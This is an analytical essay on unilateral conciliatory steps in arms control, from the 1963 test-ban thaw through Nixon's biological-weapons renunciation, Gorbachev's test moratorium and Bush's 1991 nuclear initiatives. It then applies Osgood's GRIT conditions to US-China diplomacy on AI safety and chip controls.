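Kennedy's conciliatory speech could have helped Khrushchev without changing anyone's feelings about the enemy. Khrushchev was telling Chinese and Soviet critics that Washington contained "sober" leaders as well as "madmen", and that Moscow should encourage the sober ones. The speech gave him evidence for this, and he was still citing it in April 1964. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that Soviet leaders believed Washington was divided so neatly, but they think the distinction helped Khrushchev justify agreements to orthodox Communists.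 This would be an example of the domestic effect Glaser described, in which an initiative strengthens the moderates in the rival's government. It supports taking unilateral steps, but gives much weaker support to the psychological theory that Osgood and Etzioni used to justify them.

### What a single case can show

Judging how much the gestures contributed requires knowing how likely a thaw was without them. Suppose someone is initially 50% confident that gestures like Kennedy's can help produce a thaw, and assumes that if they can, the chance of a thaw in the conditions of 1963 was 90%. If they cannot, a thaw could still have happened for other reasons. The table shows how confident this person should be after seeing the thaw.

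| Chance of a thaw if gestures have no effect | Confidence in gestures after the thaw |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 80% | 53% |

The more likely the other causes made a thaw, the less the events of 1963 should change anyone's mind about the strategy. Cuba, China, the economy and Kozlov's illness all favored a thaw, so the lower half of the table seems more realistic, which makes the thaw modest evidence for the strategy. The calculation also assumes that the case was chosen without regard to its outcome, but Etzioni wrote about 1963 because a thaw had occurred. A fair sample would include initiatives that the other side did not reciprocate, such as Khrushchev's troop cuts in the 1950s.

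The nearest thing to a control is Kennedy's brief postponement of underground tests in January 1963. The same two leaders were in power and faced most of the same pressures. The pause came without a major speech or a change of policy, and the talks collapsed within days. This suggests that favourable conditions were not enough, and perhaps that the public explanation in June made a difference. But the comparison is imperfect, because an agreement in January still depended on inspections, which the July treaty avoided, and because Kozlov had gone by July.

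A single case can still refute a sweeping claim, such as the belief of some critics of unilateral steps that the Soviet Union would treat any conciliatory act as weakness and exploit it. In 1963 it responded to a conciliatory speech and a conditional halt with praise, restraint and a treaty that in some respects favored the United States. Critics can still argue that Khrushchev had his own reasons, but that is a different objection, and a government considering an initiative could check whether its own rival has similar reasons.

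The episode offers almost no evidence about how long an initiator should persist. Moscow responded within days, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to take a second or third step without a reply.

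## Other unilateral steps in arms control since 1969

In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests. The United States kept testing, so he had to decide several times whether to extend the moratorium, a decision Kennedy never faced. Bidgood and Revill compare this moratorium with Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and George H. W. Bush's nuclear cuts in 1991 to find out when a rival responds to a unilateral step. The Soviet Union responded to Nixon's step by agreeing to a treaty that it secretly broke. It responded to Bush's cuts with its own eight days later.

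### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant to incapacitate rather than kill. It would keep only defensive research, for example on immunisation, and the Defense Department would work out how to dispose of existing stocks. Nixon set no conditions, but he hoped other countries would follow, and he endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty banning such weapons.

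These weapons worked, but the United States hardly needed them. After extensive trials on land and at sea, the army believed it could carry out a large biological attack. However, its stock was limited, and the president's scientific advisers thought biological weapons were slow, unreliable in the field and hard to store. A week before the announcement, participants in a National Security Council meeting judged their value for retaliation "not great". The United States kept its chemical and nuclear weapons.

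The decision also relieved political pressure. Soviet diplomats called the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam a crime against humanity. In a petition with 5,000 signatures, signers demanded an end to the use of herbicides and a review of the whole policy. Nixon wanted to be seen as a peacemaker, but in private he was dismissive of the treaty that followed, and he did not mention the renunciation in his memoirs.

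Washington apparently gave Moscow no private notice and concentrated on proving afterwards that it had kept its word. In July 1971 it began destroying stocks and converting facilities, which the press covered widely, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit one of the converted sites.

The Soviet Union took more than a year to respond diplomatically. It had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that this was changing, and by the following March the Soviets had submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. The two governments presented identical texts in August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Both governments cared more about the talks on strategic nuclear weapons. They weakened the British draft considerably, and the convention has no system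 of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme during the 1970s, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the convention.

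Soviet leaders may have wanted an advantage, or they may have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Sergei Rogov, a senior Russian expert on the United States, later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American research on biological weapons continued after 1969. Osgood described this kind of enemy image, and even open destruction and a visit by a minister did not overcome it.

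The Soviet deception did less damage than it might have, because the United States had never relied on biological weapons to deter an attack. Nixon had kept the nuclear deterrent, as Osgood's first rule requires, and this protected him from a partner that cheated. Osgood's tenth rule, on verification, was less useful here because nobody could verify the Soviet response, although Nixon's government tried to make its own steps easy to check.

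### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 28 July he wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. He announced this publicly the next day. The United States did not stop, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times. The Soviet Union went 19 months without a test, during which the United States carried out more than 20. Gorbachev ended the moratorium after an American test in February 1987.

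According to Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, the political scientist Alexander George thought the offer had too many conditions to count as GRIT. That is fair to its wording, but Gorbachev ignored his own condition for more than a year. This makes it one of the few real examples of Osgood's ninth rule, which is to continue even if the other side doesn't reciprocate.

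Gorbachev said he wanted to get arms control out of a dead end. New talks on nuclear and space weapons had opened in Geneva the day after he took office, and they were going slowly. He was also less attached to nuclear weapons than his predecessors. Zubok notes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Gorbachev had made his career in an agricultural region and encountered nuclear issues only after joining the Politburo, the party's top body.

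Reagan's officials saw the moratorium as propaganda, and some of their reasons were good. They believed the Soviet Union had tested unusually often just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". The United States was building up its arsenal, including a new bomber, the large MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. Soviet modernisation had slowed, so a joint halt would have held back the Americans more.

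They also suspected that Gorbachev was trying to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit gives this some support, since it describes how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons. And they remembered that Khrushchev had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961. Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, wrote that many of them were determined "never to be taken in again".

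The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium made things worse. He gave private and public notice almost simultaneously, which Matlock called "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". The Americans behaved similarly. When Gorbachev's letter arrived, they hurried to invite Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada, and a White House spokesman publicised the invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

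Better diplomacy would probably not have produced a joint halt to testing. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, an argument that applied however sincere Gorbachev was. Reagan's officials also rejected any moratorium without verification. In 1986 the Soviet government let scientists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan, but this did not change American policy on testing.

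### Did the moratorium help?

In *GRIT, Gorbachev and the End of the Cold War*, Collins (1998) argues that Soviet persistence "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion and distrust of Soviet motives", in a passage that Bidgood and Revill quote. Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, say that it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, US allies and a few officials in the Reagan administration.

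The moratorium also kept testing on the agenda. American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and formal negotiations followed. In 1988 the two countries visited each other's test sites and measured explosions together. This allowed two treaties from the 1970s, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, to enter into force in December 1990.

It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Gorbachev's restraint. In September 1984, Reagan had already proposed visits to test sites, and the treaties limited explosions without ending them. So the two sides ended up following an American plan, and the moratorium may have helped mainly by making it easier for the Soviet Union to accept that plan without looking weak.

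Collins's claim about GRIT is also modest, since he called Gorbachev's use of such a strategy "perhaps unconscious" in his 1999 reply to Ralph. In *Security Dilemmas and the End of the Cold War*, Ralph (1999) agreed that GRIT had helped to end the military conflict but thought the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Ralph also suggested that Washington held back because it doubted Gorbachev's ability to carry out his programme, not his intentions. If so, Gorbachev could have convinced Washington of his goodwill and still received little in return, because a successor might have reversed his policy.

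Collins replied that the Americans were simply accepting concessions without making any in return, and he thinks this did harm later. Russians came to feel betrayed by the West, and in the 1990s nationalist politicians used that feeling to oppose NATO enlargement and further arms treaties. An unanswered initiative can therefore do harm even if the initiator keeps its deterrent, because its people remember that their country made the concessions.

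Congress, rather than the president, reciprocated another Soviet moratorium of the same period, on testing anti-satellite weapons. In 1983 Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, promised not to be the first to put such weapons into space. Gorbachev continued the halt in testing, and the Reagan administration tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985. According to Bunn and Holloway, Congress then cut off money for tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviets kept to their moratorium. Congress maintained some form of this restriction until 1995. Osgood wrote as if the initiator were addressing a single government, but a legislature can sometimes reciprocate when the executive refuses.

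### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines. He took strategic bombers off alert, along with missiles due for removal under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which he and Gorbachev had signed in July, and cancelled several new missiles. He said he would do all this whatever Moscow did, but he listed in detail the Soviet measures he hoped to see in return.

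Bush's main concern was the safety of Soviet weapons. In August a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev for three days in a failed coup, and Americans wondered who had controlled the nuclear arsenal while he was held. If both countries withdrew their tactical weapons, the Soviet ones would end up in fewer and safer places. Bush also wanted to save money, at a time when the federal deficit was about $200 billion.

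The United States sacrificed less militarily than the list suggests. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so the United States had much less use for nuclear artillery in Europe. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled weapons "a terrible program". The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was more reluctant, because his staff thought tactical weapons reassured allies.

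On the morning of the announcement, the senior American diplomat in Moscow briefed Gorbachev, and Bush then telephoned him. Bush also spoke to Yeltsin and to the leaders of Britain, France and Germany. Gorbachev replied on television on 5 October, after calling Bush. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from ships. He took bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert. He also offered cuts below the START limits and stopped nuclear tests for a year. Bush and Yeltsin announced further measures in January 1992.

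Gorbachev's advisers were less enthusiastic than he was. According to his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, many senior officials doubted that the American offer was genuine. The expected savings may have helped persuade them, since a Soviet official calculated that the new measures would save about 11 billion roubles. The defence minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to scrap all the country's nuclear bombers.

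Some effects went beyond the two arsenals. Gorbachev's new test moratorium, which Yeltsin extended, prompted members of Congress to propose an American one, and Bush signed it into law in October 1992. The same idea had failed in 1985, but by 1992 the Cold War was over. *A Bold Peace Offensive to Engage North Korea* (Aum and Lopez, 2020) argues that the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea also helped persuade North Korea to accept nuclear inspections in 1992.

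Verification was the weak point, because the two countries had not agreed on inspections or a common standard for what counted as withdrawing a weapon. In *Lopsided Arms Control*, Gottemoeller (2000) recalls an acquaintance from the Russian navy telling her that the navy had taken the warheads off its ships but still judged captains by how well their crews were trained to handle nuclear weapons. When she said that the US Navy had dropped this training to save money, he did not believe her, because he could not see why anyone would change procedures without a formal agreement.

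This is one officer's account, but it shows how two governments can keep a promise and still disagree about what they promised. Gottemoeller suggested broad guidelines, visits to each other's ships, and a gradual move towards full verification. The two governments never turned the cuts in tactical weapons into a treaty, and no treaty limits these weapons today.

### Missiles, satellites and New START

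Three more recent examples have had weaker results. The first concerns the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019, after the United States announced its withdrawal, Russia said that it would not deploy such missiles in any region unless American ones appeared there. It later offered mutual inspections.

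The United States and its NATO allies accused Russia of having already broken the treaty with its 9M729 cruise missile, so the pledge looked empty to them. The United States showed no interest in discussing the pledge until early 2022. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025, and in December it announced that a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, was on duty in Belarus.

Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst who contributed to the study by Bidgood and Revill, thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, because Russia deployed no meaningful number of these missiles between 2019 and mid-2025. He acknowledges that Russia may instead have been unable to build them in quantity yet. If so, it gave up very little by promising not to deploy them.

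The same objection applies to the American pledge of April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. Such tests, like Russia's the previous November, scatter debris that can damage other satellites. The United States had not destroyed a satellite in this way since 2008, so it gave up little by promising. Other countries made the same commitment, but Russia and China did not. The UN General Assembly supported it in December 2022, and 54 space companies endorsed it. Tong Zhao, another contributor to the study, thinks Russia and China resist such proposals more when they come from the United States, and recommends letting less aligned countries lead. That might spread a norm, but it would do less to show a rival that American intentions had changed.

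New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. In March 2026 Stefanovich wrote that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits informally. This arrangement resembles Schelling's restraint without trust more than GRIT. It is also fragile, because some people in Washington want more weapons in response to China's build-up, which a Russian promise does not limit.

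### Large steps or small ones?

The three main cases mostly support Bidgood and Revill's advice to take steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, over Osgood's advice to start with small steps. Bidgood and Revill also advise governments to act when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their weapons.

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Nuclear initiatives, 1991 |
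|---|---|---|---|
| **Military sacrifice** | Small | Small at first, then growing | Moderate: many weapons, most of declining use |
| **Reversal** | Hard after the stocks were gone | Easy | Hard for destroyed weapons, easier for stored ones |
| **Private notice to Moscow or Washington** | Apparently none | One day | A few hours, with a briefing and a call |
| **Relations at the time** | Tense | Mistrustful, but improving | Good |
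| **Agreed verification** | None | None | None |
| **Answer** | A treaty, secretly broken | No halt; later talks on verification | Large cuts in eight days |

How reversible a step was fits the pattern better than how much it sacrificed. Nixon gave up weapons of little military value, but he destroyed them, and he got a treaty. Gorbachev's sacrifice grew with every month he did not test, but he could have resumed testing at any time, and the Americans kept reminding him of that.

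The table gives less support to the advice about private notice. Bush gave Gorbachev less warning than Gorbachev had given Reagan. Bush explained his plan in person, but he had also known Gorbachev since 1985 and had just worked with him against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Good relations probably mattered more than the sequence of messages. Bidgood and Revill themselves conclude that a fair amount of trust must exist before a rival will read such signals correctly, which would mean that initiatives work best between governments that already trust each other and so need them least.

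A fourth case shows that a large concession does not guarantee a quick response. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw many of them from Eastern Europe. He asked for nothing specific in return. The cuts were hard to reverse and plainly reduced the threat to NATO. Yet, according to Collins, the new Bush administration was still cautious in early 1989 and called its policy "status quo plus".

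Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, counts Bush's approach as a form of GRIT. It did combine unilateral action with an invitation to reciprocate, and it covered several kinds of weapon. But Bush began with a very large step and specified the response he wanted, both of which Osgood advised against.

The two kinds of advice may be compatible if Osgood's small steps belong at the beginning of a thaw and large, irreversible ones become possible near its end. Between 1985 and 1991 the steps grew from a pause in testing to troop cuts and then to the removal of whole classes of weapons. But several treaties, a new Soviet foreign policy and the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe came in between, and any of these, rather than the earlier steps, could have built the trust that Bush relied on.

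### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases cannot support general conclusions. The cases differ in the size of the step, the state of relations, the economy, domestic pressure and the leaders involved, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one factor.

Choosing cases by their outcome, as Etzioni did with 1963, can also make initiatives look more successful than they are. Suppose governments took 100 unilateral steps and rivals answered 20. If historians wrote about 80% of the answered steps and 20% of the unanswered ones, they would describe 16 of each. A reader would conclude that half of all initiatives succeed, when only 20% did.

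Bunn and Holloway cite research suggesting that uncertainty about the rival's response has often kept governments from taking a first step. The steps they did take may therefore have had better prospects than those they decided against.

Whether a unilateral step seems to have succeeded can also depend on when it is judged. Nixon's renunciation looked like a success in 1972 but much less of one after the anthrax deaths in 1979. Gorbachev's moratorium had failed by February 1987 but looked more useful in 1990.

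In July 2017 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, proposed talks and a series of peaceful steps. North Korea responded with a nuclear test and more missile tests, but Moon persisted. In 2018 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met him three times and announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. Aum and Lopez present this as an example of GRIT. By the end of 2019, after talks with the United States had failed, Kim had declared his moratorium over.

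### Statistical studies of reciprocity

Statistical studies avoid part of this problem because they use long records of events instead of a few famous episodes. In their 1990 book, Goldstein and Freeman studied forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used event data, which are lists, taken from press reports, of what governments said and did to each other. Coders score each event for how friendly or hostile it is. A country's net cooperation towards another is the total score of its friendly acts in a period minus the total score of its hostile ones.

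They analysed these scores with vector autoregression, a method that predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. This separates the effect of a government's own friendliness last month from the effect of its rival's. The researchers can then simulate an initiative by adding cooperation to one country's score and calculating how the others would respond.

In a simplified example with two countries, each country's net cooperation score in a month is half its own score from the month before plus a fifth of its rival's. Both start at zero, and country A then takes an initiative worth 10 points. The table compares a single initiative with one repeated every month and with a series that grows by 10 points a month.

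| Months after A's first initiative | B's score after a single initiative | B's score if A repeats it monthly | B's score if A's initiatives grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 34.0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 88.4 |

A single gesture's effect fades within a year. Repeated gestures hold B at a higher level while they continue, and growing gestures keep raising it. Goldstein and Freeman found a similar ranking in their simulations with real data. A single initiative was not enough to overcome bureaucratic inertia in the rival's government, a sustained series did better, and a series with steadily growing cooperation did best. They also described Soviet policy in the mid-1980s as a super-version of GRIT.

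These results support Osgood's advice to persist and to enlarge the steps, but the ranking follows largely from the method. If a model assumes that a rival always returns a fixed share of the cooperation it receives, more cooperation must produce a larger response. The model leaves out a rival that exploits cooperation by answering small steps and then stopping. The more informative finding is that the powers reciprocated at all. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, a later study using the same method, also found reciprocity in nearly all of the pairs of Middle Eastern states with sustained conflicts that it examined.

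Schneider and colleagues tested the claim about Gorbachev using monthly data on Soviet behaviour towards the United States from 1948 to 1989 (504 months), controlling for American behaviour in the same month. Soviet net cooperation rose by about 35 points when Gorbachev took office and stayed higher. They found no additional effect in the months when he announced any of 21 initiatives, including the test moratorium and its extensions.

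This result is weaker evidence against GRIT than it seems, because it concerns Soviet behaviour. It means that the Soviet Union was not noticeably more cooperative in the months of its initiatives than in other months under Gorbachev. It provides little evidence about whether the initiatives made the United States more cooperative, as Osgood predicted. A better test would measure American behaviour and look for a response over the following months or years.

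Such a test would still depend on rather crude data. The two main collections of events are supposed to measure the same thing, but their monthly scores for Soviet behaviour between 1979 and 1989 correlated at only 0.52. Schneider and colleagues also note that their coding gives little weight to tacit bargaining. If a government quietly decides not to test a weapon, newspapers may have nothing to report, and the data would then omit its restraint.

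## Unilateral steps between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems, and each sees AI as part of a contest with the other. Several authors recommend that one or both governments act on AI safety without waiting for an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recommends that states share safety research unilaterally, partly to signal cooperative intentions. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes that each country take precautions for its own reasons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts Sheehan's idea. *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends small steps to build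 trust.

None of these four works mentions Osgood or GRIT. Applying Osgood's conditions to AI goes beyond what they argue, and the numerical examples and ratings of possible steps here do not come from them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals, but they start from the theory of costly signals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "What unilateral mechanisms could reduce racing?" among its open research questions.

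GRIT needs a secure base from which to take risks, steps that can grow and that the rival can check, a consistent policy, and a rival that is at least partly afraid.

### A secure base

A superpower with 1,000 warheads could put ten into storage and lose almost nothing, because the rest would still deter an attack. It may be harder to give up part of a lead in AI, because a small lead can grow into a large one if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

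Suppose country A is three months ahead of country B, and some measure of AI capability doubles at the same fixed interval in both. The last column shows how much lower A's capability would be if it paused for one month.

| Capability doubles every | A's capability compared with B's | Effect of a one-month pause by A |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 6% lower |
| 3 months | 2 times | 21% lower |
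| 1 month | 8 times | 50% lower |

A one-month pause in AI development is a small step while progress is slow, but becomes a very large one as progress speeds up. Osgood wanted the initiator to decide when its steps should become riskier, but a pause of the same length can become riskier without the initiator choosing it. A government that wants to experiment with pauses should therefore do so early.

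Analysts disagree about how much a lead in AI would matter militarily. Some cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Patell and Guest also doubt that AI will give any country a decisive advantage, because the country would first have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

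If the doubters are right, both countries' nuclear weapons already provide the secure base that Osgood's first rule requires, as the superpowers' weapons did in 1962. Nuclear weapons would protect even the country that was behind in AI. If the doubters are wrong, that country has no secure base.

The country that leads in AI has more room to take unilateral steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work at the critical time. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, favours cooperation that would bring both countries to transformative AI at about the same time, because this would preserve the balance of power. On that view, a shrinking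 American lead would be less of a loss.

### Steps that can grow

Nuclear warheads have no civilian use, so a government can scrap some without giving up any commercial activity. AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that, for this reason, AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military applications. The same model may write accounting software and find weaknesses in a power grid's computers. A general cut in AI development would therefore have large economic costs, while narrower steps, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, would not affect most of the competition.

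Companies also do most AI development. Kennedy could halt American atmospheric tests in a speech because his own government carried them out. A president who wanted to slow AI development would have to regulate or persuade companies that compete with each other for customers, as well as with China. Chinese developers have commercial motives too. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all Chinese models are open source, so users can download and modify them, and that China chose this approach to spread its models at home and abroad. They advise Washington not to press for restrictions on open models, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

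A rival may nevertheless hold a government responsible for what its companies do. Patell and Guest cite a study which found that Chinese military researchers reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently connected the company's capabilities with American state power. An ordinary product launch might therefore contradict a conciliatory speech given the same week, which would make Osgood's demand for tight control over the whole policy very hard to meet.

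The two countries have many small steps to choose from, so they can easily vary them as Osgood advised. Enlarging the steps is harder because they have no common unit. Storing ten more warheads than last time is plainly a larger step, but the two sides might disagree about whether a published safety test is a larger step than an incident report. Computing power comes closest to a common unit, since a government could limit how much developers use to train a model and then lower the limit. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would restrain them less each year.

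### Steps that the rival can check

In 1963 each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that current methods of assessing what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A pause in training would therefore be hard to verify, like a ban on underground nuclear tests without inspectors.

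Doing something is much easier to prove than refraining from it. If a government publishes a method for testing models, its rival can run the test. Anyone can examine an open Chinese model once its developer releases it, although this reveals little about unreleased models.

Sheehan thinks conversation can also serve as a partial check. An American official can't just believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a danger seriously, but over several meetings the official can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and worked on safeguards. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from its intentions. This falls well short of verification, since a government can understand a danger and still decide to run the risk.

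Xiao points out that an AI system may malfunction in a way that looks like a deliberate attack, a problem that nuclear test bans hardly had. Because such systems act quickly, the other government may have little time to tell the difference. One such accident could undo a long series of conciliatory steps.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

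That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. The two governments had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, so it resembled two simultaneous initiatives more than a bargain. But they gave up little, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. Neither can check whether the other is keeping its word.

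Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. According to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, they signed nothing on the subject. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two official accounts of the summit and found that both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship.

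At the Washington summit in September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in their dialogue by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

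Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced the most specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

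These agreements are useful, but none has visibly stopped a project in either country. The incident channel resembles the hotline of June 1963, which also came out of talks and did not reduce either side's forces. In the clearest case of reciprocation, which did not involve AI, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes this as an answer to the welcome Trump had given Xi in September.

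### Chip controls and mixed signals

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new measures also cover chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips.

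Osgood would have objected, since his fifth rule rejects mixing threats with conciliation because each makes the other less believable. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles made it easier for Washington to dismiss his troop cuts, and a Chinese official could similarly dismiss the talk of guardrails. Xiao warns that when people think of AI as a race, policymakers interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as hostile.

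According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He also called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Several experts likewise want to keep safety talks separate from chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours much tighter controls and thinks they would not prevent cooperation on safety.

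The history of the test ban gives this approach some support. In 1963 the Soviet media refrained from criticising the underground tests the United States carried out soon after signing the treaty. Two rivals can evidently cooperate on one matter while competing hard on another, as long as both want the cooperation for its own sake. Such cooperation may be enough for exchanging safety tests, but it is less likely to achieve GRIT's aim of making each side feel safer about the other's plans.

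Chip controls are also not threats in the ordinary sense, and a government could defend them as part of the secure base that Osgood's rules protect, since a larger lead lets it risk more. But they hold the other side back. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese chip-makers were probably many years behind. Beijing may see such a limit as an attempt to keep China behind, whatever its purpose.

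American policy has not been consistently hostile either. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200 under licence, and Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as evidence that Washington has not fully committed to a race. But Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips. They may have feared becoming dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off. If so, the earlier restrictions had undermined the concession.

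The United States could follow Osgood and keep its chip controls, but it would need a settled policy with a stated purpose, and officials would have to avoid tightening the controls in the week of a summit. A president could go further by promising to add no new restrictions for six months and inviting China to respond in a way of its choosing. Sheehan opposes using the dialogue to bargain over chips because he thinks a government that adopts safeguards only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. This promise would largely avoid his objection, since the United States would not be demanding safeguards in return.

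Changes of leadership are a further difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The theory of costly signals usually assumes that a state's intentions stay the same, but governments change and so do the people in them, especially when great power comes within reach. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A Chinese planner could believe this and still prepare for Trump's successor.

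### Does fear drive the rivalry?

Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They quote another researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of such a race. Kulacki (2025) makes a related claim in the title of an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. If this is right, the greatest danger is that American fear of a race will cause one, as in the spiral model. China might start racing because it believes the United States already is.

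The evidence for Chinese restraint comes mostly from what China says and does in public, as Rendall and colleagues admit, and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed how much a government can hide. American fear and ambition are hard to separate. Bessent expressed fear in his remark about dangerous Chinese models, but Trump has also declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States seems to fit Glaser's description of a state that is both insecure and greedy.

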